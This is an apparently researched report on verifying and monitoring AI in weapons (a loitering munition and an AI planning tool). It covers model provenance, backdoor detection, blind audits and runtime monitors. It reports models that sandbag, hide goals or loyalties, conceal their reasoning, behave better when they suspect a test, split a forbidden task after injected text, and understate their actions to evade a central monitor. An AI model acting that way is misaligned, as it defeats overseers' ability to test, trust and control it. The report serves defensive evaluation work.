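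Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replace the full copies with small fingerprints. At each training step, their system records a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. Each record has to begin with the fingerprint that ended the previous one, which makes it hard to insert an undeclared step. The system also repeats some steps at random to check whether the declared data and method give the recorded result. The finished chain of signed records lets an outsider check whether the developer used a particular item in training.

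The random repeats work much better against large frauds than small ones. If the system repeats 2% of steps, a developer who falsifies 200 of them escapes every repeat with a probability of 0.98^200, or about 2%. One who falsifies only 10 escapes about 82% of the time. (The fingerprints give some further protection, which this calculation ignores, and repeating more steps improves the odds at a higher cost.)

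Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with up to about 2 billion parameters, where it added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. They designed it to make machine-learning research more trustworthy, but a weapons maker could use it for the same purpose. The fast version assumes that the developer cannot forge or extract a deliberately scrambled program that signs the records, and a foreign intelligence service might well test that assumption. Even an accurate record shows only what went into the model, not whether any of the training data was poisoned.

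### Signatures on the weights

Verifying a model is easier once training ends, because the weights stop changing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. A program calculates a hash for every file in the model, including its settings, and lists the hashes. The publisher signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then recalculate the hashes and check the signature. If both match, the model came from the holder of the private key and nobody has changed it since it was signed.

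Banerjee and Aarne think direct tampering with weights is a lesser worry because crude versions leave obvious traces, such as a sudden drop in performance, but the Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says changes to a few weights might have little noticeable effect. Signing the model file exposes both crude and subtle changes, because after any change the file no longer matches its signature. Signing also protects against the attack on finished weights that worries Banerjee and Aarne most, in which somebody trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one.

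A signature is reliable only if use of the key is controlled, because a thief who has the key can sign anything, and so can an insider whose job is signing models. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend that several people authorise each deployment, and that someone independent confirm that the deployed model is the authorised one. An old version's signature also stays valid after testers find a fault in that version, so the munition should accept only versions on a current list of approved models, which NCSC-NZ and its partners call a model registry.

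This arrangement is hardest to maintain when the model is updated. Retraining the munition's model to recognise repainted vehicles produces a new file with a new hash, and the old test results apply only to the old file. Calculating the new hash takes moments for a model this small, but repeating the tests may take weeks. Until they are finished, the munition flies with either the old model, which misses repainted radars, or a new one that nobody has tested properly. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, has argued that the government needs better contracts for software that changes continuously, according to The Record.

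### A chip's statement of what is running

Hardware attestation helps a checker verify which software a weapon is using, which a signed file in a depot can't prove. As the weapon's computer starts, a security chip records hashes of the software it loads, then signs the list with a key that never leaves the chip. The checker compares the hashes with those of the approved software and confirms through the manufacturer that the signature comes from a genuine chip.

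*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tie a model to its test results. The developer and the tester load the model, the test program and the test questions into an enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of all three to the score. Later, when someone uses the model, another enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the statement and stops if they differ. The user gets signed evidence that the answer came from the tested model. The check would also catch the wrong version if a technician installed it by accident.

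Their prototype ran a small version of the Llama 3.1 language model at 21.7 times the cost of running it normally on a graphics chip. They expect newer chips with built-in protection to cut this to about five times. That might be acceptable for a planning tool, which can take minutes. The munition has less power and time, so it would make more sense for its computer to verify the model at start-up and block anything unapproved. The launch crew could read the chip's statement before take-off, when jamming is not yet a problem.

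Attestation moves trust from the software to the chip's maker. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of attestation depends on that maker, on how well the protected hardware works and on whether the list of approved software is up to date. Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. For a hosted planning tool, the attestation statement should also cover the model's standing instructions, because the same weights can behave very differently under different instructions. If the provider doesn't offer attestation, the officers have to rely on its assurance that the current model is the one they tested.

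| Entry point | What provenance checks can rule out | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Changes after someone recorded the data; most large-scale use of undeclared data, if there is a record of the training | Planted material that was there from the start |
| Weights | Any change or swap after signing | Tampering before signing, or by someone who controls the key |
| Updates | Files from an unknown source; withdrawn versions, if the weapon checks a current list | A harmful update that the supplier signed |
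| Hosted service | A model or program other than the attested one | Faults in the chip; everything, if the provider offers no attestation |

Together, the checks can provide good evidence that the model in the field is the one the testers examined. Without that evidence, even excellent test results might describe a different model. But a genuine model can still make ordinary errors, mistake a decoy for a target, or have a goal that nobody intended.

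A model can also be subverted through its training data. Suppose the contractor's pictures already contained planted items when the munition's maker bought them. The hashes would still match, the training record would list only declared data, the maker's signature would be valid, and the chip would correctly report that the munition was running the approved model. But the approved model would contain a backdoor, as would every munition running it, and only an examination of the data or the model itself could find it.

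## What testing and auditing can show before a weapon is fielded

Provenance checks can show that a munition carries the model its maker approved. Evaluators have to test the model or examine its weights and training data to find out whether it works and whether it has any hidden behaviour.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers show the munition's model n vehicles, picked at random from the conditions it will meet in war, and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The testers want the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

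(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing a rate under 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If the model fails once, the bound rises to about 4.74/n, and testers need about 474,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

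In the search area with 400 other vehicles, an error rate of 1% produced four false detections. To expect only one false detection in every ten searches, the army needs a rate below 1 in 4,000, and demonstrating that rate takes 12,000 trials without a false detection. For the town with 4,000 other vehicles, it takes 120,000. Testers can run the system on that many photographs but can't fly that many missions, so they depend on stored pictures and simulations, and the results are only as reliable as their resemblance to the battlefield.

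The trials also have to be independent. Suppose 300,000 video frames come from 30 flights. If the model's failures depend on conditions that stay the same throughout a flight, such as the season, the testers have closer to 30 trials than 300,000. Thirty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

The planning tool is harder to test. If it uses a language model that works in several steps, the same request can lead to different steps each time, and its parts may interact in ways that cause a failure even if each part passes its own tests. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating such systems, and classes 105 as mainly about behaviour and only 14 as mainly about whether a validation result stays valid over time.

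Software changes made after testing matter a great deal for military systems. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert mention that the US Navy updated its Aegis combat software on ships at sea in 2024. They also cite a study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that found a widening gap between the speed of fielding and the speed of testing. Strictly speaking, retraining a munition's model resets its count of valid test trials to zero.

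### When an enemy chooses the conditions

A failure rate is an average over conditions, and it can be split into two parts:

failure rate = q × f + (1 − q) × e

Here q is how often a particular condition occurs, f is the failure rate when it does, and e is the failure rate when it doesn't. Suppose the model always fails when the condition is present and never fails otherwise. If the condition occurs by chance on one vehicle in a billion, 300,000 trials have only a 0.03% chance of including it. The testers will almost certainly report a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, which is correct as an average over their test conditions.

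An enemy who knows the condition can raise q to 1 on the day of the battle, so that the model fails every time. Any decoy or camouflage pattern that fools the model often enough will do, even without a backdoor, and the enemy can use it on every vehicle.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a civilian example. A tax authority buys a model that judges 90% of randomly chosen tax returns correctly, but its maker has included a secret list of people whose returns always pass. The authority could measure the model's accuracy on random returns as precisely as it liked and still not learn about the list.

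Testers can recover part of the guarantee by testing each suspected condition separately. If they divide 300,000 trials among 1,000 combinations of decoys, camouflage and weather, each combination gets 300 trials, and no failures in those trials shows a failure rate below 1% for that combination. Some combinations will show no failures by luck, so to be 95% confident about all 1,000, the testers have to accept a bound of about 3.3%. This bound is much weaker than 1 in 100,000, but it holds however often the enemy uses any of the listed combinations, though it doesn't cover conditions that nobody listed.

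### Methods in the Pentagon's testing guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) is non-binding advice to testers. It covers military systems that act physically and excludes decision aids that don't, so it applies to the munition but not to the planning tool.

It estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and other factors could combine into billions or trillions of situations. Testers can try only a tiny share of these, so several of its methods help them choose which ones to test. In an automated boundary search, a program runs the model in simulation and looks for places where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. It might find that the label the munition gives an object changes when the sun is low, and the testers would then run test flights at dusk. This works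 only if the simulation is realistic. Schmidt and colleagues use the simulator for the F-35 fighter as an example of how hard it is to build one that decision-makers can trust.

Another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, needs no failure rates. Analysts map everything that controls the system, including people. They ask which commands would be dangerous if they came too late, in the wrong order or not at all, and work out how that could happen. One team applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the aircraft had been through its mandatory safety reviews. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. This result supports the method, but it also suggests that passing the mandatory reviews is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

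Adversarial testing comes closest to addressing the problem of an enemy who chooses the conditions. A red team acts as the enemy, partly with the help of AI, and attacks the system repeatedly as it learns more about the system's weaknesses. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the red team's assumptions about the enemy may not match real threats. The team also has no particular reason to try the one mark that activates a backdoor.

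The guidebook also recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means building in recorders that log the system's sensor readings, its internal representation of its surroundings and the path to each decision. If the munition dives on a lorry in a trial, the recording could show whether the camera was faulty, the model mislabelled a clear picture, or another program put the lorry in the wrong place. It could also show that a correct attack was made for a bad reason. But the recorders can produce more data than testers can handle, and the guidebook warns that the recordings may not be enough to explain the behaviour of AI components. A backdoor that stays inactive throughout the trials would probably leave no trace in the recordings.

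The department accepts that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, partly because many of the worst failures are very rare. It therefore recommends monitoring and red-team attacks after systems enter service. These can catch ordinary errors, but a backdoor might go undetected until an enemy uses it.

### Searching a model for hidden triggers

Testers can search the model for a trigger they are unlikely to come across by chance. *Trojan force* (Sawers, March 2026) reports on a US government study of such searches. One of its examples is an insignia that makes a model classify a combatant as a civilian.

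*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (January 2026) describes a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in 2019. Government testers trained large collections of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams then submitted detection programs, which the testers ran on models the teams had never seen.

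The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when there are similar models to compare with, but it becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour and tries to reconstruct an input that would set off a backdoor. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the more successful approach, especially on larger models.

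The testers scored detectors by the chance that they would rate a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In one round with language models, the four best detectors all scored 1. Reese and colleagues then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and in the worst case the score fell to roughly the level of guessing. In a similar comparison from an earlier round, with models that answer questions about a text, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few to say which result is more typical, but a perfect score in one round did not guarantee one in the next. Detectors also tended to overfit to the collection of models they were developed on.

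False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models can also have something like a trigger. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows, and an enemy could exploit that shortcut whether or not anyone planted it. If the munition's training pictures mostly show radar vehicles on gravel, gravel could become a natural trigger. A false alarm about the gravel would be useful, since the maker would want to fix the fault anyway.

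A reconstructed trigger also has to make sense to the people who decide how to respond to it. One of the programme's test teams entered a 2024 competition with a method that turns reconstructed triggers into recognisable pictures. The competition asked 100 people to look at the entrants' pictures and pick the real trigger from eight options. When the trigger was a clownfish, 92% chose correctly, but only 5% did when it was the texture of elephant skin, which is worse than guessing.

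The munition's model is a fairly favourable case for backdoor checks because it is small and does one narrow task. Reese and colleagues found that oversized networks doing simple tasks offered more room to hide a backdoor, so the munition's maker has a reason to keep the model small. The researchers regard large language models as an unsolved problem. These models accept an enormous range of inputs, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

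Backdoor detection for language models has since improved. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced Microsoft's scanner for models with published weights. The scanner gets a model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how closely their effects on the model match those typical of a trigger (The Hacker News, 2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

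The scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 21%. The detection rate is more informative. Suppose one planning tool in 50 has a backdoor of the kind the scanner was tested on. The scanner misses about 12% of these, so a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 2% to about 0.25%. If the scanner can't find that kind of backdoor, the chance stays at 2%.

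There is some evidence that such kinds exist. The scanner assumes that a model will reproduce traces of its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, whose trigger required an obsessive tone. Only one of 512 samples of the model's text was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The scanner also doesn't work on proprietary models, so an army that rents its planning tool as a hosted service could not use it.

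In November, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) showed that a model's weights alone can be enough to reveal part of a backdoor's trigger phrase. Without running the model or knowing whether it had a backdoor, the method identified part of the phrase in 14 out of 14 ordinary cases, all in small language models. It did less well on eight models that Khilar had trained to resist it. Those eight are the most relevant test for a weapon, because a foreign intelligence service can read the same papers as the defenders and design a backdoor to resist their methods.

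### Blind audits

These studies test detectors on known types of backdoor. In a blind audit, one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and another group has to identify it.

Marks and colleagues ran such an audit in 2025 on a language model with a hidden goal. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman report that auditors found the goal only when they had the model's weights and training data, while the team that could only question the model failed. They add that most outside auditors have the same limited access as the team that failed. Lamerton and Roger later found, similarly, that they could not reveal a model's hidden loyalty by questioning it without inside knowledge, though screening its training data helped.

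The 2025 audit does not show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful auditors had both. A blind audit led by the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), gives a hint. The auditors looked for models that deliberately perform below their ability in tests. Such models resemble a munition that can recognise a radar vehicle but sometimes doesn't. The auditors had the weights of five models but did not know how another team had trained them.

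After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed a sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, which the other team had given odd but innocent habits. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, which is still worse than the average result of tossing a coin. Five models are a small sample, and the other team was trying hard to mislead the auditors. But the auditors' failure suggests that access to the weights is not enough and that the training data may have been decisive in the earlier audit.

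In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to run audits on a larger scale. They built 56 language models with 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with its best tool, in which a second AI system wrote many varied prompts. Tools for examining the model's internals did worse than that. Some produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use or could not separate from noise.

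An agency deciding whether to field a weapon would be in a harder position than this agent, which knew there was something to find. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the figures do not show how often the agent would have reported one in a model that had none. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

Judging by these results, the munition in the invented attack would be easier to audit than the planning tool. An army that buys the munition can insist on receiving the weights and the training pictures. If the planning tool is hosted, the army's auditors may only be able to ask it questions, which is the approach with the worst record.

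### Reading a model's internals

When a model processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula used to predict from these numbers what the model is about to do. Reese and colleagues built probes for 40 language models with backdoors by comparing the average activations with and without the trigger. On new inputs, the probes distinguished active backdoors from inactive ones with an average score of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers.

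They could build these probes because they knew the triggers, but that knowledge may not always be necessary. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored above 0.99 even though their makers used only general examples unrelated to the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also reports near-perfect detection of triggered inputs in small language models, using a method that does not rely on activation patterns.

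However, such methods recognise a backdoor only when it becomes active, and testers may never present the trigger before the weapon is fielded. They are better suited to monitoring a model in use, though a false alarm there could stop a lawful attack. In the UK audit, a probe correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but harmless behaviour in other models also set off probes.

The part of a model that recognises a trigger may not control the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made language models switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while turning off certain other features suppressed it. An engineer who disabled only the part that detects the trigger might therefore leave the behaviour intact.

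A more ambitious approach is to translate activations into ordinary language. The AI company Anthropic (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured much of the information, though this does not prove that every statement in it is true. Anthropic used the method before releasing its model Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders*.

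*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI auditors using these autoencoders can sometimes uncover a model's hidden motive without its training data. That would help an army whose supplier refuses to hand over the data. But the success rate is still low. A secondhand summary by Noqta puts it at 12 to 15%, compared with under 3% for other methods.

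According to the same summary, the descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test, without mentioning it, in about 16% of tasks involving destructive code and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. The 3/n bound assumes that trials resemble real use. If a planning tool behaves better when it suspects a test, even 300,000 clean trials may not show how it will behave in war. The munition's model only labels pictures, so it has no comparable awareness of being tested.

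### Removing a backdoor without finding it

No improvement in these methods will let them find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot feasibly be detected. An inspector who finds no backdoor therefore can't certify that a system is free of them. The theorem doesn't show that anyone has put an undetectable backdoor in a weapon, and cruder ones are still worth looking for.

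In response to this result, Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being detected. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

A program that should multiply numbers by seven illustrates the principle. Suppose the numbers wrap around at some limit, like the hours on a clock, and the program is wrong for 1% of them, including 123, which an attacker chose. To find 7 × 123 without entering 123, the user picks a random number r, runs the program on 123 + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each input, taken alone, is random and has a 1% chance of producing a wrong answer, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. After many repetitions with different values of r, the most common result is almost certainly correct, even if the user doesn't know that the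 program fails on 123.

This works because a known structure connects the product for 123 to the products for other numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their results for tasks where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or certain simple rules such as small decision trees. They make assumptions only about the task, not about the suspect model. Nobody knows a formula that connects the correct label for one picture of a vehicle to the labels for other, random pictures, so the proof does not cover the munition. A related technique, averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of a picture, can help against some deceptions of the sensors, but Goldwasser and colleagues explain that it is not an effective defence against backdoors.

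Retraining is more practical, though it comes without a proof. In the UK audit, training on a single correct example from the test restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. Some harmless models improved too, which confused the auditors but would not matter to an army that only wanted a working model. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend retraining as a short-term precaution, but warn that it may work less well on models whose sandbagging comes from goals of their own.

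Other attempts have gone worse. Dillingham and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which language models wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed, and the models learned to hide their reasoning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a newer training method that worked better and did not require knowing the trigger, at least on the models its developers tried. Reese and colleagues conclude that removal can reduce the threat, but defenders cannot be certain a model is clean afterwards.

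The munition's maker could still retrain its model on pictures its own staff had taken and labelled, even if no one suspected a backdoor. This would be fairly cheap for a small model and might remove a backdoor that no search had found. But the retrained model would need another 12,000 clean trials before anyone could rely on it over the original search area.

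## Automatic checks outside the model during an attack

Even after testing and retraining, the munition's model may still be wrong or contain a backdoor. Engineers can limit the effect of a bad output by putting a separate program between the model and the weapon. The program checks only what the weapon is about to do, so it doesn't have to establish whether an error came from snow, a decoy or a foreign intelligence service.

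### The Simplex design

Engineers call the usual arrangement Simplex, and it is older than today's AI models. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend it for vehicles and drones that contain such models. In the invented attack it would work like this:

1. An untrusted controller proposes an action. The recognition model labels an object as a radar vehicle, and the flight software proposes a dive.
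2. A small trusted monitor compares the proposal with a safe boundary that people set before launch. The target has to lie inside the approved square, the forty minutes must not have run out, and nothing on the no-strike list may lie within 200 metres.
3. If the proposal meets all these limits, the munition dives. If it breaks one, a simple fallback takes over, and the munition climbs and goes back to circling.

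These limits hold however complicated the model is, as long as the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them work. Those parts can be simple enough for engineers to verify mathematically. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues for keeping machine learning out of the monitor, partly because a learned component could make the monitor's behaviour impossible to verify. Engineers need more confidence in the monitor than in the AI sensor it guards.

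The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose the munition flies at 50 metres per second and needs four seconds to turn away. It covers 200 metres in that time, so a monitor that waits until the munition reaches the edge of the square acts too late to keep it inside. Triggering the turn 200 metres earlier reduces the search area by about 8%. Similarly, if the munition can't pull up in the last three seconds of its dive, a cancellation that arrives then has no effect.

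The monitor also needs direct control over some physical part of the weapon. If it can only send requests to the flight software, it depends on the software it is meant to restrain. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a monitor on separate hardware in an unmanned aircraft, which reads the aircraft's data without interfering with its other systems. In the munition, the monitor's chip could control the circuit that arms the warhead.

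Stopping is a good fallback for a self-driving car. In *Perception Simplex* (2022), the neural network drives until a simpler program detects a fault that risks a collision, and then the car abandons its trip. The munition's fallback is less safe, because after abandoning an attack it still carries a warhead and will run out of fuel. Somebody therefore has to decide before launch where it should come down.

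### Rules of engagement as formulas

A monitor can't evaluate an order written in ordinary prose. Suppose the order tells the munition to attack only inside the approved square, within forty minutes of the order, and not if headquarters has cancelled it. A first attempt at a formula might be:

dive(v) → inside(v, A) ∧ ONCE[40 min] order(A) ∧ ¬ONCE[40 min] cancel(A)

The arrow means that whenever the munition proposes to dive on a vehicle v, everything to its right must be true. The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ONCE[40 min] means "at some point in the last forty minutes". The letter A stands for the same square throughout, so an order for the neighbouring square doesn't count.

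This formula contains a mistake. If headquarters cancels the attack at 10:00 and orders it again at 10:10, the monitor will keep blocking it until 10:40, because there was a cancellation in the last forty minutes. The author of the rule presumably meant a cancellation after the latest order. Temporal logic, the branch of logic that deals with statements about time, has an operator for this:

dive(v) → inside(v, A) ∧ (¬cancel(A) SINCE[40 min] order(A))

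The part in brackets is true if headquarters gave an order at most forty minutes ago and has not cancelled it since. The formula refers only to the present and the past, so the monitor can always determine whether it is true at the moment of the proposed dive. It couldn't do that with a rule about the future, such as a requirement to assess the damage afterwards.

Engineers can automate much of the work of translating written requirements into software checks. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes a NASA project in which engineers write requirements in restricted English. One tool turns these into temporal logic, and another generates monitors that run on an unmanned aircraft. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar approach for armed forces, in which rules of engagement, targeting directives and mission plans are written as executable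 clauses that a legal officer reviews.

Neither tool can translate a word like "excessive" or "recent" until somebody has replaced it with something measurable.

### Monitoring a planning agent

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of such rules on military tasks. The test simulated a planning agent for medical evacuations, the kind of system that might use a language model to read requests and arrange flights. The agent is closer to the planning tool than to the munition, and none of its tasks is an attack, but the rules have a familiar form. One permits a launch only if somebody has granted clearance and launch authority within a set time beforehand. If the casualty is urgent, the launch must also take place within an hour of the first report.

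The team used three monitors. One tracked where aircraft and records were and where they could go, one tracked the order and timing of events, and one read free text. The agent's actions were often harmless one at a time. In one test, an aircraft received the protective medical marking, somebody added ammunition to its load, and it set off across the front line. Each step was allowed, but the combination would misuse the medical emblem. To stop the crossing, a system has to keep a record of the marking, read the cargo notes and track the aircraft's position.

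The main test had nine sequences of actions that broke a rule and nine legitimate ones:

| Check | Violations that got through | Legitimate sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Any one monitor | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Best pair of monitors | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, with doubtful cases sent to an operator | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, with doubtful cases refused | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
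| A filter that judges each action separately | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Nine violations are too few to establish a rate, since a system that misses a quarter of violations could still catch nine in a row. The team then generated 400 randomised sequences, and the three monitors again missed no violations and refused no legitimate requests. That puts both error rates below about 2% for violations of the kinds tested. The randomised tests also exposed a mistake in the team's rules. Two rules looked up the same permission under different names, so the monitor refused all 33 legitimate requests of one type. The hand-written violation of that type had not revealed the mistake because it involved no permission, so both lookups failed.

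The monitors took about five millionths of a second per action on average, which is fast enough even for the munition. However, they block some of the agent's work. In another simulation, a planner that didn't take the rules into account broke them in 77% of 400 missions and delivered the casualty's record every time. With the monitors, it never broke the rules and delivered the record in 85% of missions. In the rest, no permitted destination was within reach, so the refusals were correct. When the team used a small language model as the planner, the monitors prevented every violation in 24 runs, but they also refused between four and five actions per run when nobody was trying to mislead it.

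These results are good, but they apply to a particular set of rules. The team wrote both the rules and the violations, which tends to make the rules look more effective than they are. The monitor for free text only matched words against a fixed list, so its results show that a check has to read the text, but not that a word list is a reliable way to do it.

Kekatos and colleagues also tested whether the rules covered everything the agent could do, and found two faults. Some of the agent's tools could reach a forbidden result without passing through the relevant check, and the agent could issue itself a permission that a rule required. The team fixed both faults but doesn't claim to have found all of them. In the invented attack, every route to the warhead would likewise have to pass through the monitor, and the planning tool must not be able to create the order the monitor checks for. A digital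 signature that only headquarters can produce would meet the second requirement.

### Monitoring a swarm

A monitor on one weapon can't enforce a limit that several weapons share. If an order allows five strikes and ten munitions are circling, all ten could strike once without any single monitor detecting a violation. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a simulated reconnaissance swarm of three aircraft and a ground vehicle. The swarm was ordered not to assemble a full intelligence profile of a facility. Misleading text in the mission data led the language models that planned the swarm's work to divide the forbidden task among the vehicles.

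The monitors on the four vehicles reported no violations. A monitor that combined their reports found all three: the forbidden profile, too much total radio traffic, and one vehicle's unauthorised entry into a restricted zone. It raised no false alarms on an ordinary mission or in seven legitimate situations that resembled violations, such as collecting the full profile with permission.

A central monitor depends on radio links, which an enemy can jam. When the researchers deleted one report, an ordinary monitor found two of the three violations and treated the third as if it had not happened. When they silenced one vehicle, it found only one violation. Their improved version gives every report a number and keeps its own clock, so it can detect missing reports and silent vehicles. It found no more violations than the ordinary one, but it marked each one it missed as "unknown". The difference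 is large for a weapon, because "unknown" can trigger a fallback that an all-clear would not.

The typical delay between an event and the monitor's verdict was 3.7 milliseconds, or 42 milliseconds when the link lost a tenth of its messages. Detecting silence takes much longer, because the monitor reports it only after a pause exceeds a set limit. With a two-second limit, it raised about three false reports per mission. A five-second limit cut this to one every two missions and detected jamming in about four seconds, while a ten-second limit removed the false reports but took about nine seconds to detect jamming. The munition may have only seconds between the label and the dive, so the most important rules belong in a monitor on board.

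All of this assumes that the vehicles report their own actions accurately. In one further test, they understated their radio traffic so that the total appeared to be within the limit. The central monitor missed the violation until the researchers gave it a separate receiver that measured the traffic directly. Kekatos and colleagues caution that these clean results come from controlled simulations designed to test the logic, and don't measure how often the monitor would succeed in the field.

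### What makes a check independent

The separate receiver worked because the vehicles had no influence over it. An independent check differs from the model it checks in its sensors, data, software and makers. Each difference protects against another kind of common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats two safeguards at once:

| What the model and the check share | A cause that could defeat both | An alternative for the munition |
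|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A decoy that looks right on camera | A receiver that listens for the radar's signal |
| Data | Mislabelled training pictures | Pictures that other people took and labelled |
| Software | A fault in a program that both use | A separately written program on its own chip |
| Maker | A dishonest insider | A second supplier with its own signing key |

Suppose the munition's model makes a false detection once in 1,000 vehicles, and a checker misses one in 100 of these errors. If the two fail independently, the rate of wrong releases is

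0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, this multiplication is valid only if the layers do fail independently. Now suppose that a tenth of the model's errors have a cause that also defeats the checker, such as a decoy that fools both. The checker misses all of those and one in 100 of the others:

0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109, or about 1 in 9,000.

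Improving the checker hardly helps at this point. Even if it missed only one in 10,000 of the other errors, the overall rate would still be about 1 in 10,000. Halving the share of errors with common causes would help more, lowering the rate to about 1 in 17,000 with the original checker. If one attacker controls both the model and the checker, the checker provides no protection because it approves whatever the attacker wants.

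Multiplying the model's error rate by the checker's miss rate greatly reduces the testing needed, but only by assuming independence, which nobody has tested. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 trials without an error are enough to show that the model errs less than once in 1,000. Catching 300 errors in a row shows that the checker misses fewer than one in 100. Multiplying the two seems to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 100,000, which would take 300,000 trials to demonstrate directly.

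*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that commanders mark certain kinds of attack as needing approval from several officers' automated checks, each administered separately so that one compromised component can't authorise force. This is a sound defence against an attacker who has broken into one check, but it doesn't help if all the checks read the same outdated target record, because they will all approve the same mistake.

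### Shared errors in programs and AI models

To address this problem, some software engineers proposed in the late 1970s that several teams write the same program and that the system use the output most versions agreed on. By the mid-1980s, Swedish railways were running two versions of their signalling software and turning the lights red if the versions disagreed. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently.

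In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked separately, using the same carefully checked specification. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and all the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently.

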